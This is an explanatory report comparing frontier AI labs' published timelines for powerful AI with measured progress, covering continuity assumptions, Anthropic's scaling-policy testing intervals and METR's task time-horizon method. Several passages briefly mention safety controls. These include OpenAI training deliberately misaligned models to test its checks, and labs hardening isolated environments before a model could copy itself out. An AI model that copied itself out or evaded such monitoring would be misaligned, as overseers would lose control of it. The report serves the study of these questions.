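# How frontier AI labs' timeline assumptions have fared against measured progress through 2026

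## What dates did the labs' safety plans assume?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three of the best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each has published safety agendas, which describe how it plans to make advanced AI safe and range from research plans to rules about when it will add safeguards. These agendas mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so the labs have to make assumptions about when those systems will arrive. Researchers call such an estimate a timeline, and "short timelines" means that very capable AI may be only a few years away. They check timelines partly against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs, used to score successive models.

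A lab's timeline affects which safety methods it pursues, because some take much longer to mature than others. A lab can fairly quickly train current models to refuse dangerous requests, run automated monitors over their output and restrict which computers they can reach. A mathematical theory of how ideal agents behave, or formal proofs about what an AI system will do, might take many years. A lab that expects dangerous systems in three years has little reason to put most of its safety staff on a ten-year programme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main statement of its research plan, described this trade-off. Theoretical approaches could give more robust guarantees but may not be ready in time, while ad hoc, empirical ones come sooner and have "rough edges".

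The labs' dated statements include forecasts, internal goals and planning assumptions, and different evidence bears on each. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. It can be checked once its date passes, though a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave only even odds. An internal goal is a target that a lab sets for its own staff. The lab may miss it because it lacked chips or changed priorities, and may hit it without ever having thought success likely. A planning assumption is a possibility that a lab prepares for whether or not it expects it, as a city builds flood walls for a river height it may never see. If the possibility doesn't occur, that alone doesn't show that preparing for it was a mistake. Evidence that it could never have occurred would show that, and if it occurred before the preparations were finished, the lab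 had planned for too late a date.

### Anthropic: from "the coming decade" to early 2027

The earliest dated statement is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic expected AI to have a very large impact, "possibly in the coming decade", and thought AI systems might by then equal or surpass people at most intellectual tasks. It was extrapolating from two trends. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation, and the computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic called its overall picture more likely than not and acknowledged that its own work on AI might bias it. The forecast is loose because the decade runs to 2033 and the company named no test for "most intellectual tasks".

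The research plan in the same document depended little on the date. Anthropic was unsure how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it proposed a range of work that would be useful whether the problem proved easy, difficult or close to impossible. It favoured experiments on frontier models, because many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It also made a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. A horizon of about ten years allowed time for both the experiments and the interpretability work.

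In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an earlier date and a more exact capability. He wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. He then set timing aside, since the essay was about the five to ten years after such AI arrives.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, repeats in full Amodei's demanding definition of powerful AI. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels. It can use every interface available to a remote worker, with more skill than the most capable humans. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body but can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run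 millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or as a team. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The statement most often cited as Anthropic's official timeline dates from 6 March 2025, when the company answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national AI plan. Its wording varies in ways that affect how to score it. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". A few paragraphs earlier, it had said more definitely that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which gives a deadline of January 2029. In the web announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The announcement attributes that expectation to *Machines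 of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had offered 2026 only as an early possibility.

The definition had also shifted slightly by the 2025 version, which requires a system to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, whereas Amodei's required it to be smarter than they are. The new version keeps the phrase "country of geniuses" but drops the millions of copies and the superhuman speed. Some of the policy requests depended on the dates. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year.

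How would anyone tell whether the forecast had come true? Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from a non-profit that studies AI risk, is an attempt to make it checkable. Its author, who doubted the forecast, inferred from Amodei's definition that powerful AI should be able to do three things with little or no human help:

- carry AI research forward at least as fast as human researchers would
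- do the remote part of scientific research at almost any given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

The author would count the forecast as false if AI systems clearly could do none of this at the start of July 2027. The forecast's probability was less clear, because "we expect" suggests more than 50% and "could" suggests something lower, perhaps above 25%. The author settled on about 50%, and complained that Anthropic had offered few intermediate predictions that would let outsiders judge the forecast sooner. The closest were Amodei's remarks that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, and might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research thought this a poor measure, because the share of code that AI writes has no clear relation to how much more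 useful work gets done.

In January 2026, Amodei revisited the date, writing that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further off. He gave it "a decent chance" of arriving between early 2027 and early 2028, and a very strong chance of arriving in the next few years.

### OpenAI: a deadline for a solution, then goals for an AI researcher

OpenAI's first dated plan, *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), set a deadline for a research result. OpenAI believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, "could arrive this decade". It gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning such a system, which means making it act as people intend. It assigned the work to a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised the effort 20% of the computing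 power it had secured so far.

In a footnote, OpenAI said it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and had chosen to aim at superintelligence because that was the harder target. "This decade" is therefore best read as a planning assumption, and the four years as an internal goal. In another footnote, OpenAI defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. Success would therefore depend on what other researchers thought of the work in mid-2027, which benchmark scores could not show.

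For OpenAI's method to succeed by July 2027, AI able to do research at about human level had to exist by then, and preferably well before. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of that ability and run it at scale with vast amounts of computation, so that AI would do much of the remaining alignment work. The team first needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping in the evaluation. It would then search the trained model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal mechanisms. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether its checks caught them.

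In October 2025 OpenAI set its own dates for automating AI research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented them on a livestream on 28 October, and Altman repeated them the next day in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. OpenAI had "internal goals" of an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of AI processors, and of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said the possible consequences were large enough that the public had an interest in knowing about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman was answering a question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He called the term "hugely overloaded" and preferred to define a more specific system.

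Press accounts sometimes made the goals sound firmer than Altman had. The Information described a "very specific prediction" by Pachocki. In his written version, Altman gave no probability and warned of total failure, so he did not forecast success.

The definition of the research intern has stayed fairly stable. In March, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that it would handle tasks that take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave the same task length but added that the tasks are well defined and that a human directs the work.

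The definition of the March 2028 system has changed more. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean AI that runs entire research projects on its own. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in their June plan *Built for broad benefit*, described a weaker "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Three months later, OpenAI again wrote of creating an automated AI researcher by that date, but now one that works under human supervision. A lab could meet the June description and still be far from having a system that runs whole projects alone.

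The safety argument had changed little since 2023. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need to work with AI systems to make enough progress on it.

### Google DeepMind: planning for 2030 without predicting it

Google DeepMind's plan of April 2025 was the most explicit about what its date referred to. Shah and colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about when powerful AI systems would arrive, but found it "plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They used Exceptional AGI as their capability level. This is level 4 on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, where it was called "Virtuoso AGI". An Exceptional AGI performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

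Shah and colleagues based much of their case for uncertainty on how widely earlier forecasts had varied. A detailed model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of 2052 for AI with the impact of an industrial revolution. Two years later, Cotra moved the median to 2040, with a 15% chance of arrival by 2030. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Shah and colleagues also cited a review of 95 older predictions, in which the experts' were indistinguishable from the amateurs'.

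They chose 2030 partly because they judged that they could make informed estimates of computing power, data and better algorithms only about five years ahead. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and an outside analysis had found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. They expected the current way of building AI to continue after 2030 but did not try to plan for that period in detail.

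Shah and colleagues therefore required safety work to be "anytime", meaning that a lab could put the mitigations in place quickly whenever they became necessary. In practice, that meant methods that fit into the way labs already train and run models, such as monitoring, access controls, and training in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. They described agent foundations (the theory of ideal agents), the science of deep learning and formal methods as longer bets that deserve investment but fall outside an anytime approach. They also assumed that progress would be roughly gradual, so that they could test each method on one generation of models before the next arrived.

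They also considered being wrong about the technology. If progress within the current approach slowed drastically, much of the research would become irrelevant, but the danger would also shrink, and the plan would fail "relatively gracefully". If a quite different kind of AI took over, they would have to rethink the whole plan. They called an Exceptional AGI by the end of 2030 only "plausible", so its absence by then would not refute them. An early arrival would be a bigger problem, because the mitigations would not be ready to apply.

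### The statements side by side

| Document | Date | Capability or result | Wording on timing | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety* | March 2023 | Human level or better at most intellectual tasks | "possibly in the coming decade" | Loose forecast |
| OpenAI, *Introducing Superalignment* | July 2023 | Superintelligence | "could arrive this decade" | Planning assumption |
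| OpenAI, same document | July 2023 | Core problems of aligning superintelligence solved | "in four years" | Internal goal |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Powerful AI | "could come as early as 2026" | Forecast of an earliest date |
| Anthropic, submission to the White House | March 2025 | Powerful AI | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Forecast of an earliest date |
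| Anthropic, announcement of the submission | March 2025 | Powerful AI | "we expect", late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast |
| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Exceptional AGI | "plausible" by 2030 | Planning assumption |
| Altman's post, in Kellogg | October 2025 | Automated AI research intern | "by September of 2026" | Internal goal |
| Altman's post, in Kellogg | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | "by March of 2028" | Internal goal |
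| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | Powerful AI | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | Forecast with rough odds |
| Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit* | June 2026 | AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | "by March of 2028 we may" | Tentative forecast |

The dates refer to different capabilities, so comparing them directly can mislead. An automated AI researcher has to master one profession, while powerful AI has to equal or beat the best people in most disciplines, presumably including AI research. Exceptional AGI is somewhat less demanding than powerful AI, requiring performance at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults but no particular speed or number of copies. Anthropic's announcement put the broadest and most demanding capability about a year before the date OpenAI chose for a narrower one. Part of that gap may reflect the difference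 between a goal and an expectation, since a company can set a goal for an earlier or later date than the one it privately expects.

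## What does the assumption of gradual progress say, and what would count against it?

A lab that misjudges when powerful AI will arrive can still be ready for it if each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last one it tested. In Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues called this premise approximate continuity. They assumed that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and research effort, with no large, sudden jumps relative to those inputs. They set no limit on how fast capabilities might rise from year to year.

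A line of calculus separates the two ideas. Write C for capability, x for the inputs and t for time. Then

dC/dt = (dC/dx) × (dx/dt)

so progress per year equals progress per unit of input, multiplied by the inputs added per year. Shah and colleagues assumed only that progress per unit of input never spikes. The inputs themselves could grow enormously if AI systems took over AI research, because a lab would then have far more research effort available than its human staff can provide. Ten years' worth of progress at the old rate might arrive in one, and approximate continuity would still hold.

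### What a lab gains from the assumption

If capabilities follow the inputs, a lab can forecast roughly what its next few models will do and prepare for that. It can fix its safety methods between generations, so it doesn't need one that works on arbitrarily capable AI. For example, Shah and colleagues wrote that a lab could improve its detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, and could harden models' isolated environments before any model can copy itself out.

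Extrapolation only works from an accurate starting point, so a lab also has to know what its current models can do. Releasing models in stages helps, because users collectively find abilities that the developer missed. Less predictable capabilities require wider safety margins. A lab can respond to an occasional surprise with a crash effort, but that takes a lot of resources, and if progress were wholly unpredictable, adequate protection would take more resources than any lab has.

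Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, also questioned the value of testing every model for dangerous capabilities before release, as many safety researchers want labs to do. Speaking for himself and not for Google in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he said he thought this gives labs a strong incentive to make the tests quick, for little benefit. He reasoned that if a lab sets its alarm level well below the point of real danger, and a test a month ago came in under that level, the new model is very unlikely to have reached the point of real danger since. He made an exception for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Small changes late in training can alter those a great deal, so a lab cannot infer from smooth changes in capabilities that behaviour will change smoothly too.

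The planning horizon is correspondingly short. In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah put it at "somewhere between three months and five years", depending on the work.

### How big a surprise is too big?

Shah and colleagues did not require perfect predictability. They could accept sudden improvements that met three conditions:

- Not too large. A model should not go from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable in one step. A moderate jump is less worrying because the harms they were planning for involve complex plans, which an unreliable system would fail to carry out.
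- Not too frequent. Surprises should be rare enough that a lab can deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- Not too general. The improvement should be confined to a narrow skill. A model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still be held back in practice by everything else it does badly.

They gave no numbers for "frequent" or "general". When they reviewed the evidence, their rough marker for size was a rise from chance accuracy to above 90% in a single round of scaling up.

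### The evidence for gradual progress

Shah and colleagues argued that progress tends to be gradual when thousands of people work on improving the same thing, because the work splits into many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one soon leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the subproblems can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, which varies less than any one of them. They checked this reasoning against a historical search by Grace and colleagues for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve, which found several events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Given how widely the team had looked, Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was relatively unlikely, and did not find the arguments for treating AI as an exception compelling. The search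 supports gradual progress as the typical case, but it also shows that very large jumps do happen, even where many people are already trying to make progress.

More direct evidence comes from benchmarks that combine many tasks. Owen found in 2024 that such scores could be predicted to within about 20 percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold rise in computation, so a model forecast to score 60% might score 40% or 80%. At the fourfold annual growth of recent years, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months. Gadre and colleagues predicted average error across 17 tasks more closely, to within one percentage point, using 20 times less computation than the model they were predicting. Ruan and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight standard benchmarks, and that the main one, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly over a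 100,000-fold range of computation.

Shah and colleagues also looked for a convincing account of how a future jump might happen and did not find one. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had pointed to feedback loops and sudden insights, among other factors. Shah and colleagues agreed that these could drastically speed up progress over time, but not relative to inputs. They took threshold effects more seriously. For example, many abilities might appear together once a model's reasoning reaches a certain level of coherence. A possible small example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, since it helps only above a certain model size. However, that size is just the point where the technique overtakes answering directly, and overall performance with the technique improves smoothly as models grow.

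Failing to think of a mechanism for jumps is weak evidence that none exists, and Shah and colleagues advised caution because no theory rules jumps out. They still judged the overall case for approximate continuity to be "relatively robust".

### Emergence, and whether it is real

The main evidence against gradual progress is emergence, in which larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack and that could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. Shah and colleagues accepted that this happens on individual tasks, but found that most reported jumps were no bigger than 50 percentage points and that only a few cases in the literature rose from chance to above 90%. They described two of these cases: OpenAI's GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, and its GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that competition organizers had picked because language models did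 unusually badly on it. In both cases, training computation had risen about tenfold or more. Few new models involve such a large increase in inputs, and a researcher who plots five models across many orders of magnitude will see sudden jumps where a denser sample would show gradual improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues went further and argued that most apparent emergence is an artefact of scoring. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, so a steady improvement in the underlying skill can look like a sudden jump. When they used measures that give partial credit instead, the trends became smoother and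 easier to predict, even on individual tasks.

The reply is correct, but it gives limited comfort about safety, as Shah and colleagues acknowledged. People usually care whether the whole task succeeds, and code that is 95% right may not run. A ten-step cyberattack, like the ten-token answer, succeeds only if every part is right, so a smooth gain in reliability per step could still bring a fairly abrupt gain in the ability to carry out the whole attack. The smooth measure may also be available only in hindsight, since researchers tend to find it after the jump has drawn their attention to the task. For code generation and many similar tasks, no obvious partial-credit measure exists.

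A second gap is that much academic work on emergence varies the size of the model but holds everything around it constant, including the prompts and the software that lets it use tools. Improvements in those things, and in the later stages of training, can add capability with relatively little computation. Shah and colleagues worried that someone outside the lab would discover a technique that anyone with ordinary access could apply to a model already in use, suddenly giving users capabilities that had never been through safety testing. Reasoning models, which combined new training methods with more computation when answering, were a large real-world test of this gap.

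### Could anything refute it?

Automated research makes the assumption hard to refute. Shah and colleagues treated AI systems that do research as additional research effort, which is one of the inputs. If a lab switched on a million such systems and its models improved ten times faster, inputs and capabilities would have risen together, so approximate continuity would still hold even during an explosion in capabilities. In a footnote, they counted a sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, which closes part of this loophole. But the acceleration has to be relative to computation, research effort and data, so a speed-up in calendar time alone still doesn't qualify.

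The assumption can be refuted only if someone measures the inputs separately from the results. Chips and training runs can be counted roughly, but research effort is much harder to count once AI supplies part of it, because a million mediocre agents may contribute less than a hundred good ones. If an analyst infers a jump in effective research effort from a jump in capability, the assumption becomes true by definition.

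Shah and colleagues allowed that a radically different training technique might produce a discontinuous improvement, though they thought it unlikely. They excluded full paradigm shifts from the assumption because such a shift would upend the whole plan anyway, so a jump caused by one would not count against it. But they defined the current paradigm broadly, as nearly anything that combines large-scale computation with learning and search, and few developments would fall outside it. It makes little practical difference which assumption failed, since a lab surprised by a new paradigm would be as unprepared as one surprised by a jump within the old one.

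The word "continuity" is itself part of the trouble. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post, traced many disagreements about AI safety to different views on this question. A commenter objected that the same event can look continuous or discontinuous depending on the time scale and on what the observer knows, and suggested Lipschitz continuity as a possible alternative. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some constant L exists such that

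|C(x₂) − C(x₁)| ≤ L × |x₂ − x₁|

for every pair of points. In words, capability never rises by more than L for each unit of input. Plain continuity can't fail on a finite set of models with different inputs, because some smooth curve passes through all of them. A stated limit on steepness can fail. Shah and colleagues needed a limit of this kind and did not give one.

The assumption may also be less useful in a fast take-off. A safety team needs time to run tests and fix the problems they reveal, and progress that is smooth relative to inputs doesn't guarantee that time. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the AI systems speeding up capabilities research could speed up safety research in the same way, provided that the lab is willing to use computation for it. He did not expect the same of governance, which calls for different skills and depends on people who may not want to hand their work to AI.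 Wiblin, who conducted the interview, summarized Shah as expecting the move from the first automated researchers to a full explosion to take years, not months. The usefulness of approximate continuity therefore depends partly on how fast progress is in calendar time.

### Measuring a break in the trend

One attempt to detect sudden changes came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, with Google DeepMind funding the work and Shah among the co-authors. Ordinary benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so a model soon scores close to 100% and later progress becomes invisible. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale using the formula

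score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how closely the benchmark's tasks cluster in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models without using any information about dates or computation. Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

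The test for acceleration fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores over time, estimated from the data where the lines met, and flagged an acceleration if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a true doubling within two to three months. It also flagged an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. On the real data, it found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just under the threshold.

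This near miss is weak evidence because the test produces so many false alarms and its threshold could as easily have been 1.9. By Wiblin's account, Shah took the same work to mean that progress still looked steady, which suggests that "steady" can describe a lot of change. The test also measures progress over time, so even a clear acceleration would count against approximate continuity only if computation and research effort had not accelerated to match.

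### OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions

OpenAI adopted a similar premise but tied it more closely to dates. The company had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, instead describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing ...". This change affected how OpenAI thought about releasing models. If AGI arrives in one leap, a lab can only rehearse for it, and should treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, which it at first withheld over fears of misuse. If progress is continuous, a lab makes the next system safe by learning from real use of the current one, so releasing models helps safety.

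OpenAI also counted on gradual release to give society time to adapt. That benefit depends on calendar time, so progress could speed up enough to remove it without contradicting Google DeepMind's assumption. OpenAI offered no measure of continuity, and *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, called its messaging on the expected pace of development confusing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that models can go through phase changes after which earlier precautions stop working, and that a lab which waits for visible harm from an exponential trend will respond too late. OpenAI had conceded part of this. It called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones, and said it might be wrong about how progress would unfold.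 OpenAI's later statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, said that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on the idea in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computation. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at a level of effective compute six times below the one that worried it. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would grow at most fourfold by the next, still leaving a factor of 1.5 before the danger level. If a model overshot anyway, Anthropic would lock down access to it, consider deleting it and revise the policy, perhaps by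 testing more often.

The scheme works only if capability doesn't leap by more than the buffer between tests and the tests keep up. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, though their range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. Multiplying that by fourfold annual growth in training computation gives roughly 24-fold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, Anthropic's fourfold interval between tests would pass in about five months. If progress became five times faster, it would pass in about a month, which is how long Anthropic later allowed for a full round of testing.

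Effective compute suits this purpose because Anthropic infers it from model performance, so it includes gains from any cause. But this also means it can't be used to detect a jump in capability relative to inputs, since a sudden leap in capability would appear as a sudden leap in effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three months to six. Anthropic said it used calendar time to track improvements made after the main training run because it had no better measure, which in effect assumes that they accumulate at a fairly steady rate. It also warned that automated AI research could bring "rapid and unpredictable advances". Google DeepMind expected such advances to be rapid but predictable from the inputs.

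### Observable tests

Several observations would count against one or more of these versions:

- A new model lands years ahead of the trend on a broad index such as the ECI, although computation, data and research effort have grown at their usual rates. This would be the clearest evidence against approximate continuity.
- Consecutive models go from near chance to above 90% on realistic tasks with many steps, and do so in several unrelated fields at once.
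- Scores on broad benchmarks repeatedly miss forecasts made in advance by much more than 20 percentage points over a tenfold rise in computation.
- A lab discovers that a model has already passed a capability threshold when its predecessor tested well below the safety buffer.
- The pace of progress in calendar time rises so much that labs cannot finish testing one model before the next is ready. This would undercut OpenAI's version and Anthropic's testing schedule, but would leave approximate continuity standing if the inputs had sped up as well.

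## How fast has the length of tasks that AI can complete grown?

The best-known measure of AI progress over calendar time is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, a time horizon has familiar units and no maximum, so one chart can show both GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks of about two seconds, and the models of 2026. The measure is useful for judging the labs' timelines, but less useful for judging approximate continuity, because METR plots horizons against release dates rather than computation or research effort.

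### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The examples they gave show what different lengths mean:

- 3 seconds: pick out the shell script from four file names.
- 1 minute: look up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
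- 56 minutes: write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
- 8 hours: rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster.

METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where a task had no usable time, a researcher estimated one.

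Next, they ran each AI model about eight times on each task, using a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and use tools. A program scored each result. When a task gave partial scores, they counted a run as a success if its score met a threshold meant to represent human performance.

They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. With natural logarithms, the same equation can be written in terms of odds:

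p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1. Its odds of success are 1 to 2 on a two-hour task (a 33% chance), 2 to 1 on a 30-minute task (67%) and 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task (80%). Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

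The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The margins of error come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and runs and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of results.

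### What a time horizon does not measure

In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) described a model's horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon may work for less than five hours, because AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go.

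A model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% time horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon on the original test was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

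METR compares AI models with people who are more like new freelancers than experienced employees. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and the people it timed had not worked on the project before. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters using a few real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

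METR's time horizon also isn't a definite measure of what AI can do in jobs outside computing. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score.

### The record from 2019 to November 2026

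METR has used three sets of tasks, so differences between its estimates can reflect a change in the tasks rather than in AI. Using the original set, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the revised version of their paper, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024, because OpenAI's o3 was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain.

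In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, removing 15 tasks, adding 73 and revising 53, which brought the total to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But the estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days (about 4.3 months) with the new task set, compared with 165 days with the old one.

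| Task set | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, revised paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| Original, with later models added | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

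Some of the apparent acceleration in January came from the new test. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought that the new tasks probably differed slightly in their distribution of difficulty. But the new test can't explain all of the acceleration, because even on the old tasks, models released since 2023 had improved faster than the long-run trend.

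| Model | Year | Original set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |
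| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | 16 hours or more |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon. The point estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish a rate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit the leading models were by then exceeding.

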